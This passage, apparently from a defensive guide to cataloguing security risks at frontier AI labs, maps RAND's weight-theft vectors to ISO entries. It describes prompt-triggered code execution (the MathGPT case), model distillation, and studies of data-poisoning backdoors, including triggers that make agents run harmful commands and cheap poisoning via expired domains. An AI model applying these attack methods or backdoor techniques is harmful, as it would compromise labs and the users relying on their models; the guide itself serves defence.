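RAND's vectors often combine a threat and a vulnerability, which ISO lists separately. For example, "Attacking non-updated software" contains both the attack (a threat) and the missing update (a vulnerability). The table therefore compares each vector with both ISO lists, as TalTech reproduces them. "Ready" means a lab can use the ISO entry once it has added the asset. "Rewrite" means the entry is about the right subject but would lead a team to check the wrong thing.

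*Author's own classification*

| Fit | RAND's vector | Nearest ISO entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Known flaws with a patch | Well-known flaws in the software |
| Ready | Known flaws without a full patch | Well-known flaws in the software |
| Ready | Social engineering | Social engineering; lack of security awareness |
| Ready | Guessing and cracking passwords | Poor password management |
| Ready | Exposed credentials | Unprotected password tables; passwords sent in clear |
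| Ready | Expanding illegitimate access | Wrong allocation of access rights |
| Ready | Code flaws in the access control system | No or insufficient software testing |
| Ready | Incorrect configuration | Incorrect parameter set up |
| Ready | Less secure copies | Uncontrolled copying |
| Ready | Less secure ways to log in | Unnecessary services enabled |
| Ready | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | Immature or new software |
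| Ready | Side-channel attacks | Interception of compromising interference signals |
| Ready | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Eavesdropping; unprotected communication lines |
| Ready | Direct physical access | Careless physical access control; unsupervised cleaning staff |
| Ready | Access to devices elsewhere | Theft of equipment; lack of control of off-premise assets |
| Ready | Penetrating hardware protection | Tampering with hardware |
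| Ready | Armed break-in | Theft of equipment |
| Ready | Bribes and cooperation | Information bribery |
| Rewrite | Individual zero-days (flaws still unknown to the vendor) | Well-known flaws in the software |
| Rewrite | Zero-days at scale | Single point of failure |
| Rewrite | Flaws in encryption or authentication | Lack of authentication mechanisms |
| Rewrite | Intentional backdoors | Tampering with software |
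| Rewrite | Stolen secrets that undermine a protocol | Forging of rights |
| Rewrite | Sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain | Tampering with software |
| Rewrite | Digital access to isolated networks | Insecure network architecture |
| Rewrite | Planted USB sticks and similar devices | Lack of security awareness |
| Rewrite | Hacking locks and cameras | Careless physical access control |
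| Rewrite | Compromised services and equipment | Tampering with hardware |
| Rewrite | Compromised third-party code | Uncontrolled downloading and use of software |
| Rewrite | Vendors with access to information | Insufficient security provisions in contracts |
| Rewrite | Extortion | Blackmail |
| Rewrite | Candidate placement | Inadequate recruitment procedures |
| None | Prompt-triggered code execution | – |
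| None | Model extraction | – |
| None | Model distillation | – |
| None | Military takeover | – |
| None | Leverage over the organisation | – |
| None | Access that the organisation's leaders approve | – |

Eighteen of the 38 vectors have a ready counterpart, 14 need a rewritten entry and six have no counterpart. Some placements are debatable. For example, "Unnecessary services enabled" describes an old login page that nobody switched off, but not a password-reset procedure that the lab needs and has secured badly.

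ISO lists "uncontrolled copying" as a hardware weakness, so the entry may wrongly go to the people who maintain servers, and they may never look for checkpoints. The entry on interference signals should name the decryption key as its asset, rather than the weights. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and its power use varies. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. Many experts think the full weights are too large to steal this way, but a decryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside a room.

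The supply chain entries need rewriting because ISO's version mostly covers whether contracts with third parties contain security provisions, which do little against an attacker who has broken into the supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments through a supplier's product. Attackers have also targeted PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. They replaced a package that a pre-release version depended on, and the replacement extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A useful entry would cover which outside code can run next to the weights and who checks each update.

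"Inadequate recruitment procedures" has a similar problem, because a foreign service can train a candidate to pass adequate ones.

ISO's "well-known flaws" excludes zero-days by definition. A lab can't list unreported flaws, but it can list the places where a single one would be enough to reach the weights. ISO includes "single point of failure" among its network weaknesses, and although the term usually concerns outages, the team can also apply it to secrecy. RAND argues that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against an attacker with two, because the attacker with 50 can defeat several layers of software in turn.

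Checking the design is also not enough for isolated networks. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret government networks find about 300 unintended communications a year. An entry titled "Insecure network architecture" would lead a team to study the network diagram, which may show no connection to the outside. The entry should cover how often the lab tests the isolation.

### Attacks that use the model itself

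Three of the vectors without an ISO counterpart exploit what an AI model does when someone uses it.

In prompt-triggered code execution, an attacker words a prompt so that the model writes harmful code, which the surrounding software then runs. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used the GPT-3 model to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker got it to produce code that gave access to the application's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. An attacker needs no more than an ordinary user account. This vector has become more important since 2024 because many more products now let models run code.

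Model extraction means working out the weights from the model's answers, each of which carries a little information about them. Using only typical API access, researchers have recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, a small part of the weights that links words to the numbers inside the model. It is much less certain that anyone could recover a whole frontier model. RAND's experts ranged from calling it very easy to calling it obviously infeasible, and nobody knows whether part of the weights would be useful to a thief. A catalogue should include extraction but mark the estimate of its feasibility as weak.

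In model distillation, someone sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has different weights but can acquire many of the same abilities. RAND includes distillation because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as theft.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) has since reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says that they held more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. These are a company's allegations about its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting them in Fortune, connects them to a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic also calls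 distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which labs routinely use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The catalogue entry should therefore specify *unauthorised* distillation, to exclude labs distilling their own models.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. An ordinary customer could easily reach that number, so a cap on each account would probably have stopped very little. RAND's level 3 benchmark includes such caps, but it also includes monitoring for unusual behaviour across all users at once, to catch an attacker with many fictitious accounts.

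The other three RAND vectors with no counterpart in ISO's lists have little to do with AI. They involve soldiers, an investor who pushes for access, and executives who secretly sell it. ISO's lists are based on the assumption that an organisation's owners and managers want to protect it.

### How much protection the size of the weights gives

An attacker who has broken into a server still has to send the weights out, and the time needed is

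*time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second*

If a lab limits a server's outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to copy out one terabyte. Such a limit doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the extreme case, in which an attacker has completely taken over the servers that run the model for customers. Even then, a cap on total uploads might keep the weights inside while customers still receive their answers, and it is relatively simple to enforce. Redwood Research leaves open whether a strict enough cap is practical. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic includes bandwidth limits in its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for its more capable models.

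Nine days is an overestimate because the thief can shrink the file. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, a quarter of the common 16. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND suggests that a portion of the weights, such as 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

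| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 TB | 9.3 days |
| The same weights cut from 16 bits to four | 250 GB | 2.3 days |
| A tenth of the original size, RAND's minimum margin | 100 GB | 22 hours |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 62.5 GB | 14 hours |

A limit of 10 megabits per second therefore helps only if someone notices the transfer within hours. RAND suggests far stricter limits. One option for level 3 is a research server that accepts any code but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years, and copying a tenth of it would take 28 years.

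RAND also suggests a more flexible version in which up to 50 researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month. This conflicts with its rule of thumb that total output should stay below 1 percent of the weights per year. With a one-terabyte model, a single researcher who used the full quota would take out 1.2 percent in a year, and all 50 would take out 60 percent. A lab should set the yearly total first, then divide it among the researchers.

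At level 4, the limit applies to every connection out of the place where the weights are stored. RAND suggests limiting output to 5 percent of the weights' size per year, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables, but says the exact threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. If a token (a word or part of a word) takes four bytes, the model could send out roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for a small group of users but not for a popular product. The lab could add more servers with their own copies, but an attacker who controlled 20 of them could steal all the weights in a year by taking a different twentieth from each. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely hindered legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

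A limit also protects only the connection on which the lab installs it. It doesn't stop someone from stealing a drive or downloading a copy that somebody shared from cloud storage by mistake. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token for its cloud storage covered more data than intended. The exposed data was several times the size of the weights in these examples, and anyone with the link could have downloaded it without accessing a guarded server.

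### Four complete entries

The entries below are for an imaginary lab. The checkpoint entry is based on an existing ISO entry, the entry on outside code is a rewritten ISO entry, and the entries on prompts and distillation are new.

| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Existing control, and where it fails | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the last week of training, on a research cluster | An intruder with a researcher's stolen login copies it | Nobody deletes checkpoints after a run | A weekly search for stray copies covers only the production servers | Search the research clusters too; give each checkpoint an owner and a deletion date |
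| Weights in the memory of a research server | Criminals hide code in an open-source package and use it to copy the weights | The server installs new versions of the package automatically | Engineers reviewed the package when they adopted it, but nobody reviews the updates | Install only fixed versions that someone has reviewed, from an internal store |
| Keys to the weight storage | A user's prompt makes the model write code that reads the keys | The model's code runs on a machine that holds the keys | A filter blocks suspicious prompts but misses new wordings | Run the code on an isolated machine without keys or a route to the storage |
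| Abilities of the model on the public API | A competitor trains its own model on the answers | Nobody compares activity across accounts | Each account has a limit, but thousands of accounts can stay below it | Look for similar prompts and timing across accounts; check who new customers are |

Each row contains one weakness. If the research cluster also has no alarm for large downloads, the team should add a separate row with the same asset and threat, because a different person will probably have to fix that weakness. Otherwise, someone could delete the old checkpoints and close the entry, and the catalogue would no longer list the missing alarm.

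The column for existing controls takes the most work, but it prevents the problem with ISO's many "lack of" entries, which a team can dismiss once it sees that a control exists. This lab searches for stray copies and reviews outside code, but the entries are still open because the search and the review each have a specific gap that an engineer can check in an afternoon.

The entry on prompts lists the keys as its asset, although the lab is mainly concerned about the weights. The attack succeeds as soon as the keys leave the machine, and at a few dozen bytes they will pass through any of the bandwidth limits above. The attacker's later use of the keys belongs in a risk scenario that links this entry to others, such as one about storage that accepts the keys from any location.

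The further controls in the distillation entry can only make the threat less likely. The lab can remove a forgotten checkpoint or move the keys, but it sells the model's answers, so a patient competitor could collect them through accounts that look normal. The team should record the remaining risk in the entry instead of marking the threat as fixed.

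## Listing the threats to training data

Training data are usually spread more widely than weights. Web pages stay on strangers' servers, contractors may keep the examples they wrote, and the lab holds raw, cleaned and merged versions of both. The team has to write its own entries for datasets, since RAND's studies have none, and it should keep three kinds of harm apart:

- **Theft:** someone copies data that a rival would pay for or that contain personal details.
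- **Corruption:** someone alters or plants data so that a model learns something harmful from them. The usual name for this is poisoning.
- **Loss of provenance:** the lab no longer knows where data came from, who changed them, or which models trained on them.

Loss of provenance makes it harder for a lab to recover from corrupted data. Suppose a supplier reports in June that an intruder altered its files in January. If the lab has good records, it can list the affected models the same day. Otherwise, it may have to suspect every model it has trained since January.

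### Testing four ISO entries

Four entries in the ISO/IEC 27005 lists, as TalTech reproduces them, look as if they should cover these harms.

| ISO entry | Theft | Corruption | Loss of provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from untrustworthy sources | No | Partly; too broad for web data | Partly; raises the question of origin once, at intake |
| Corruption of data | No | Partly; suggests changes to stored files | Only if someone alters the records |
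| Input of falsified, corrupted data | No | Partly; listed for insiders only | No |
| Illegal processing of data | Partly; covers misuse of personal data | No | Partly; covers a legal result of missing records |

Once a lab has named the dataset, it can use other ISO entries for theft, such as "theft of media or documents", "disclosure" and "sale of personal information".

The entries on corruption need rewriting. Nobody vouches for most of the web, so "data from untrustworthy sources" applies to nearly everything a lab collects there. A more useful entry would name a way for a stranger to get text into a particular dataset. ISO lists "corruption of data" among unauthorised actions, which will lead a team to look for someone who breaks into storage and changes files. But a poisoner can publish a web page and wait for the lab's own software to collect it, which the software is authorised to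 do. "Input of falsified, corrupted data" covers false data entered by a dishonest employee, and the team can extend it to contractors who write training examples.

The ISO threat "illegal processing of data" matters when a lab buys data with an unclear history. *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), a short Chinese news item from Sina, reports that Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI labs with training data, has been looking for failed or acquired start-ups that will sell their internal chats, emails and code. The people who wrote those messages probably never expected a model to train on them. A lawyer who reads the ISO entry might ask whether the purchase is legal, but an engineer won't learn from it to keep proof of the seller's rights attached to the data for years. ISO's "lack of audit trail" is a suitable vulnerability to pair with this threat.

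All four entries also focus on data collection or on the stored files. Poisoned data can pass every check at both points and cause harm months later, when a model trained on it receives inputs that nobody thought to test. An entry on corruption should therefore list the future model as an asset alongside the dataset.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual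 numbers in the weights) from scratch. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

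They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor in these tests made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A catalogue that cites the figure of 250 documents should also record the study's limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that labs apply before release.

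Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 percent poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts, which is generous but reasonable for an agent that many people use. By that measure, the largest model's backdoor worked on about 93 percent of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10 percent with another. Smaller models were less vulnerable. Ordinary tests of the agents' abilities showed no sign of a problem.

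The attack weakened sharply with less poison. At one two-hundredth of the original amount, about 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in the matching run at the full amount. So ten times the 250 documents used in the earlier study barely produced this more complicated behaviour. The lower-dose results come from single runs. Hu and colleagues also kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered.

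### Why the share of bad data is a poor measure of likelihood

A team might rate poisoning as "very unlikely" whenever an attacker could control less than, say, 0.001 percent of the training data. In the 2025 study, 250 poisoned documents made up more than that share of the smallest model's training data and less than that share of the largest model's, yet the attack worked on both. Under such a rule, collecting more data also lowers the rated likelihood, although the attacker's task stays about the same and the larger collection offers more places to plant documents.

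A count is more informative:

*documents that get through = documents planted × fraction that passes the filters*

If a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 through, while one who can plant only 1,000 gets 10 through. The team can estimate how many documents one outsider could publish in its data sources, and it can test its filters on harmless dummy documents. The number needed to affect a frontier model is unknown, so 250 is a useful reference point, but a lab shouldn't assume that smaller numbers are safe.

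Adding clean data may even make an attack stronger. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German to 72 percent of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast, without which the training data doesn't show whether the odd behaviour goes with Michael or with number lists in general.

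The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7 to 16 percent when the trigger was present. The clean data have to resemble the poison, and the language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't mean that every large dataset strengthens every attack. But it weakens the case for checking a supplier's delivery by training a small test model on that delivery alone, because the files could pass the test and still create a backdoor once the lab mixes them with the rest of its data.

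The share of bad data is still the right measure for general damage to quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean ones. They measured how much worse the corrupted models became at predicting clean text, and found that the loss approximately follows

*Δ ≈ C × εᵃ*

where *Δ* is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), *ε* is the share of poison, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants change with the size of the model and the stage of training, so a lab can't simply copy their values. A catalogue therefore needs two entries for corruption, one for junk that lowers quality, which the team can score by share, and one for backdoors, which it should score by count.

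Attackers can also use poisoning to steal training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which 100 poisoned samples make a fine-tuned model reveal proprietary training examples.

The rate at which examples came out nearly word for word stayed between about 6 and 7.5 percent as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. A team that finds poisoned samples in a fine-tuning set should therefore also check whether the model can leak the rest of the set.

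### The NSA and CISA guidance

The most detailed official advice on these harms is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but a lab can adopt most of its ten controls.

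| Harm | Controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Classify data and restrict access; encrypt; use secure storage; process data in trusted infrastructure; mask personal details; erase old drives | Copies that suppliers keep |
| Corruption | Choose reliable sources; check hashes; sign each revision | Data that were already bad on arrival |
| Loss of provenance | Keep a signed ledger of origins and changes that nobody can rewrite | Origins that the supplier never recorded |

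The tenth control, regular risk assessment, applies to all three harms. The agencies also list missing metadata (information about a dataset's structure, purpose and collection) as a separate risk. This is the closest thing to an existing entry for loss of provenance.

Some large datasets are only lists of links, and some of the linked domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace their contents. The agencies put the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some, which is within the budget of OC1, RAND's weakest attacker class. A good defence is to use hashes, which are short codes computed from files that change if anyone alters the files. If the dataset's curator recorded a hash for each item, the lab can discard whatever has changed.

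Hashes don't help when the first recorded version is already poisoned. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before one and have them copied before anyone reverts them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, equivalent to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is more than the 0.1 percent Hu and colleagues used. A lab that collects pages itself has no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest accepting information only if it appears on many sites, and avoiding web-crawled data altogether if an organisation can't check it, which a frontier lab is unlikely to do.

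A catalogue shouldn't list the size of a dataset as an existing control against backdoors. The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues later found that a small, fixed number of poisoned samples can succeed despite far more clean data, and the results of Clarke and colleagues suggest that adding clean data can backfire. A backdoored model may also show no change in performance until the trigger appears, so it may escape the agencies' suggested test, which treats abrupt changes as signs of an attack and gradual ones as natural drift.

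### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach. The company recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected.

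The extent of the theft is less certain. According to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure the company had not confirmed. The data may have included customers' datasets and information about confidential projects. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, cautions that outsiders do not know how much annotated data or process knowledge leaked. He reports an alleged asking price of $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays its contractors every day.

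A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The report also covers lawsuits alleging that Mercor trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims, but they show how a supplier's poor records could create legal problems for a lab.

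The threat to list is theft by criminals who enter through a supplier's software. ISO's entry on third-party contracts is of little use against this or other supply chain attacks, but the lab can limit what the supplier holds, in what form and for how long. The lab should also write a second entry for the instructions it gives contractors, because these can reveal training methods, a type of algorithmic insight, even if no finished dataset leaks.

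### Three complete entries

These entries are for an imaginary lab. The theft entry borrows its threat from the Mercor case, but the retained projects are an assumption.

| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Existing control, and where it fails | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written examples at a data contractor | Criminals enter through malicious code in an open-source tool and copy the examples | The contractor keeps readable copies after delivery | The contract requires deletion, but nobody at the lab checks | Demand proof of deletion; deliver work in small batches and encrypt each one |
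| The next model, which will train on web pages | An outsider publishes documents that plant a backdoor | The lab accepts unlimited text from unknown sites | A filter removes badly written text, but fluent poison passes | Limit text from unknown sites; test the filter with dummy documents; restrict what the finished model can do without approval |
| Source records for a fine-tuning dataset | An engineer merges several datasets and loses the source labels | The merging software doesn't copy the labels | A ledger records each dataset on arrival, but not after merging | Give every example a permanent identifier; block training runs that include examples without one |

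The entry on web pages needs a different closing date from the others. Once a model has trained on the pages, fixing the filter protects only later models. The team should keep the entry open until the lab has retired every model that trained on the unfiltered text and every later model built from one of them.

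## Listing the risks from staff and contractors who have access

A researcher who opens a weight file every week, or a technician who replaces drives in the data centre, doesn't have to get past the lab's defences as an outside thief would. Catalogue entries for staff and contractors should therefore list a different kind of vulnerability, which is how much one person can do alone before anyone notices, rather than the access that person needs for work.

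### Who can copy the weights and who can only use the model

The team should first list the people who have access. The table shows a starting list for an imaginary lab. A real lab should fill it in from the permissions on its systems, because job titles don't reliably show what people can open.

| Group | Can they copy the weights? | What else they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Some can, because their tools read the full file | Unpublished methods, early versions of models |
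| Infrastructure engineers | Often, because they run the storage | Keys, backups, the power to give others access |
| Security staff | Perhaps, by changing permissions | Logs, alarm settings, a list of known gaps |
| Executives | Rarely, but they can order someone to do it | Plans, summaries of the most valuable insights |
| Cloud and data-centre workers | They can touch the machines; the hardware may still protect the data | Cables, discarded drives |
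| Contractors | Rarely | Instructions for training data, internal tools, offices |
| Outside evaluators | Usually not | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off |

AI agents with their own logins also belong on the list, but they need separate entries.

The catalogue should have separate columns for copying the weights and using the model through an interface. Someone who copies the weights can keep the model for good, while an interface user gets only its answers, and only until the lab closes the account. Interface access can still lead to serious harm. An evaluator may have a version that answers dangerous questions so that those answers can be tested, and anyone who borrows the evaluator's login gets the same version. The entry for evaluators should therefore list the model's abilities as the asset.

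The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which gives security recommendations from an association of frontier AI companies, advises labs to write a clearly scoped acceptable-use policy for outsiders who test their models. Such a policy helps honest evaluators know what is allowed, but it does little against a thief who has an evaluator's password.

Attackers have used suppliers' access in this way before. RAND cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, where the intruders used a login stolen from a subcontractor. It also cites a 2022 breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, in which the attackers came in through a vendor and reached 366 companies. If a contractor's login were stolen, the lab would see a valid user connecting from a familiar place, so the entry should record what that user can reach and whether anyone would notice unusual use.

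### How far the ISO personnel entries go

ISO's vulnerability list has eight personnel entries. Five suit an AI lab once the team has named the asset, but the other three would lead the team to check the wrong thing.

| ISO entry | Fit | What a lab should write |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of personnel | Ready | Name the few people who can approve access or recover keys |
| Insufficient security training | Ready | Name the group and the missing subject |
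| Incorrect use of software and hardware | Ready | Name the tool and the likely mistake |
| Lack of policies for telecommunications and messaging | Ready | Include research discussions in private chat apps |
| Unsupervised work by outside or cleaning staff | Ready | Include data-centre technicians and vendors who work remotely |
| Lack of security awareness | Rewrite | Staff know the rules but not which of their ideas are secret |
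| Lack of monitoring mechanisms | Rewrite | Name the action that nobody reviews |
| Inadequate recruitment procedures | Rewrite | A newcomer who passed every check can read everything |

RAND cites a case that closely matches the entry on cleaning staff. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

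The motives need more work than the weaknesses. One motive that ISO lists for insiders, "intelligence", may refer to spying for a state, but the word doesn't tell a team how a state would get an employee to help. The lab should add at least four things:

- **Conviction.** Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba because of her political views. A pay rise would not have stopped her.
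- **Recruitment by a state.** An intelligence service looks for people with access, then for whatever might move them. The first contact is often professional, from someone who lies about who they are.
- **Coercion through relatives.** The employee may be loyal and well paid, but have parents in a country whose government wants the weights.
- **Planted candidates.** The person works for the adversary before applying for the job.

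Each of these makes a common control less useful. For instance, debt checks won't identify someone who acts out of conviction, and a loyalty interview won't reveal a threat that develops two years later.

### RAND's 2026 study of human intelligence

The fullest list of these methods comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They held a two-day workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, gathered separate contributions from ten more, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. Participants gave yes-or-no answers on what each class of attacker could do, and the researchers combined these into scores from 1 to 5.

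A candidate attack vector had to pass a five-part test:

1. It directly helps an attacker reach or learn an insight.
2. It is feasible, or there is evidence that it is.
3. It calls for different security measures from the other vectors.
4. It differs from the vectors in the 2024 study, or needs changes to apply to insights.
5. Security professionals can clearly tell it apart from the others.

The third condition is good for any catalogue, because a team gains little by keeping two entries that lead to the same control.

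The result was 44 vectors in nine categories, and the study counts six of them as new. Seven of the 44 fall under human intelligence, and the experts consistently treated this as the most important category:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** The adversary pays an employee, asks for a favour, or finds someone who already has a grievance or a cause.
- **Extortion.** The adversary often creates its own leverage. It persuades someone to break a rule that seems trivial, then reveals that the act was serious, perhaps criminal, and threatens to report it. Threats can also extend to the target's family.
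- **Seduction.** An agent begins a romantic relationship that may last for years. Frontier researchers are a small community who meet at the same events, which makes them easier to find.
- **Candidate placement.** Besides training new applicants, a service can use agents it trained long before it chose the target.
- **Leverage over the organisation.** An investment or grant looks harmless at first and later becomes a means of forcing access.
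- **Former employees**, who take their knowledge with them.
- **Elicitation.** Someone steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret, and the researcher never realises what has happened.

The study marks only the last two as new, but seduction had no entry of its own in the 2024 list either. Elicitation is perhaps the most important addition for an AI lab, because it doesn't require a disloyal employee. Researchers like to discuss their work, and it isn't always obvious which details are too valuable to publish.

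The experts' agreement deserves some weight, but the group was small. Three members specialised mainly in human intelligence and one in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how spies work than how much the proposed defences would hamper a lab's research. In the 2024 study, the experts had agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their opinions on the feasibility of human intelligence attacks had varied widely.

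These methods become more useful to a security team once it writes them as entries with specific weaknesses. The lab below is imaginary.

| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Existing control, and where it fails | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a research server | A state threatens a researcher's parents to make him copy them | One researcher can export files alone | A manager approves the project once, but nobody checks each export | Require a second approver; offer confidential help to staff under pressure |
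| An unpublished training method | A supposed academic draws it out of an engineer at a conference | The engineer doesn't know which details are secret | Yearly training covers suspicious emails but not conversations | Give each project a short list of what staff may discuss |
| Design documents for the next model | A planted employee collects them | New staff can read every project's documents | The background check confirms degrees and jobs, which are genuine | Open each project only to people who work on it |
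| Abilities of an unreleased model | An evaluator's colleague borrows the login | The evaluation team shares one account | The contract forbids sharing, but the lab can't see who is typing | Issue personal logins that expire when the test ends |

The first entry would also apply to a researcher who took a bribe. The team can keep one entry for both cases or, as the five-part test implies, split them because they need different measures. Confidential support may help someone whose parents are in danger, but it won't stop someone who wants the money.

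### What each security level adds

The table shows the main measures concerning people that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each of their five levels for insights.

| Level | Measures added |
|---|---|
| 1 | None aimed specifically at insiders |
| 2 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; training about adversaries who seek secrets; protection for whistleblowers; a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Screening of new hires in sensitive roles; temporary administrator rights; formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour; random spot checks |
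| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; approval of foreign travel; reporting of relationships that could create pressure; compulsory holidays; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on insights; no staff who work across the most secret compartments; possibly housing on site |

The measures at level 2 are cheap, and most labs could start on them at once. At this level, "need to know" means that managers stop sending sensitive results to the whole company. Level 3 formalizes this by dividing secrets into compartments, each with a written list of members and software that keeps everyone else out.

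The level 4 measures include compulsory holidays, because an employee who hides misuse may need to be there every day to keep hiding it, and a replacement may notice what is wrong. They also include the "canary trap", in which a lab gives different people slightly different versions of a secret document. If one version leaks, its changes show whose copy it was. A lab that tries this with a training recipe will need to choose changes that don't spoil experiments that use the recipe.

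Compartments are also the main defence against planted candidates. According to the study, such people remain hard to detect, so the lab limits what any one of them can learn. This hinders AI research, because good ideas often come from combining work on data, architecture and training.

The experts disagreed most sharply over measures that reduce productivity or change a lab's culture. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had these drawbacks, but they differed on whether a given lab's secrets justified them. A catalogue can help labs decide if each entry names the insight that the measure would protect. For example, a lab would find it hard to justify requiring travel approval for everyone to protect "research", but much easier to justify requiring it for the six people who know a particular method.

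RAND puts most measures for protecting weights from insiders at level 3. At that level, it expects a lab to limit who can copy the weights and how, require several people to authorise sensitive actions, and have a specialist outside team test the defences by acting as an insider. These measures also help against outsiders, because a hacker using an employee's laptop is hard to tell apart from the employee.

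### Two-person authorisation and time-limited access

Under two-person authorisation, an engineer who wants to move a weight file submits a request with a reason. A second person who understands the task checks the request, and the system moves the file only after both have approved. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "quorum-based access" and recommends it for security-critical tasks, noting that it guards against mistakes as well as malice.

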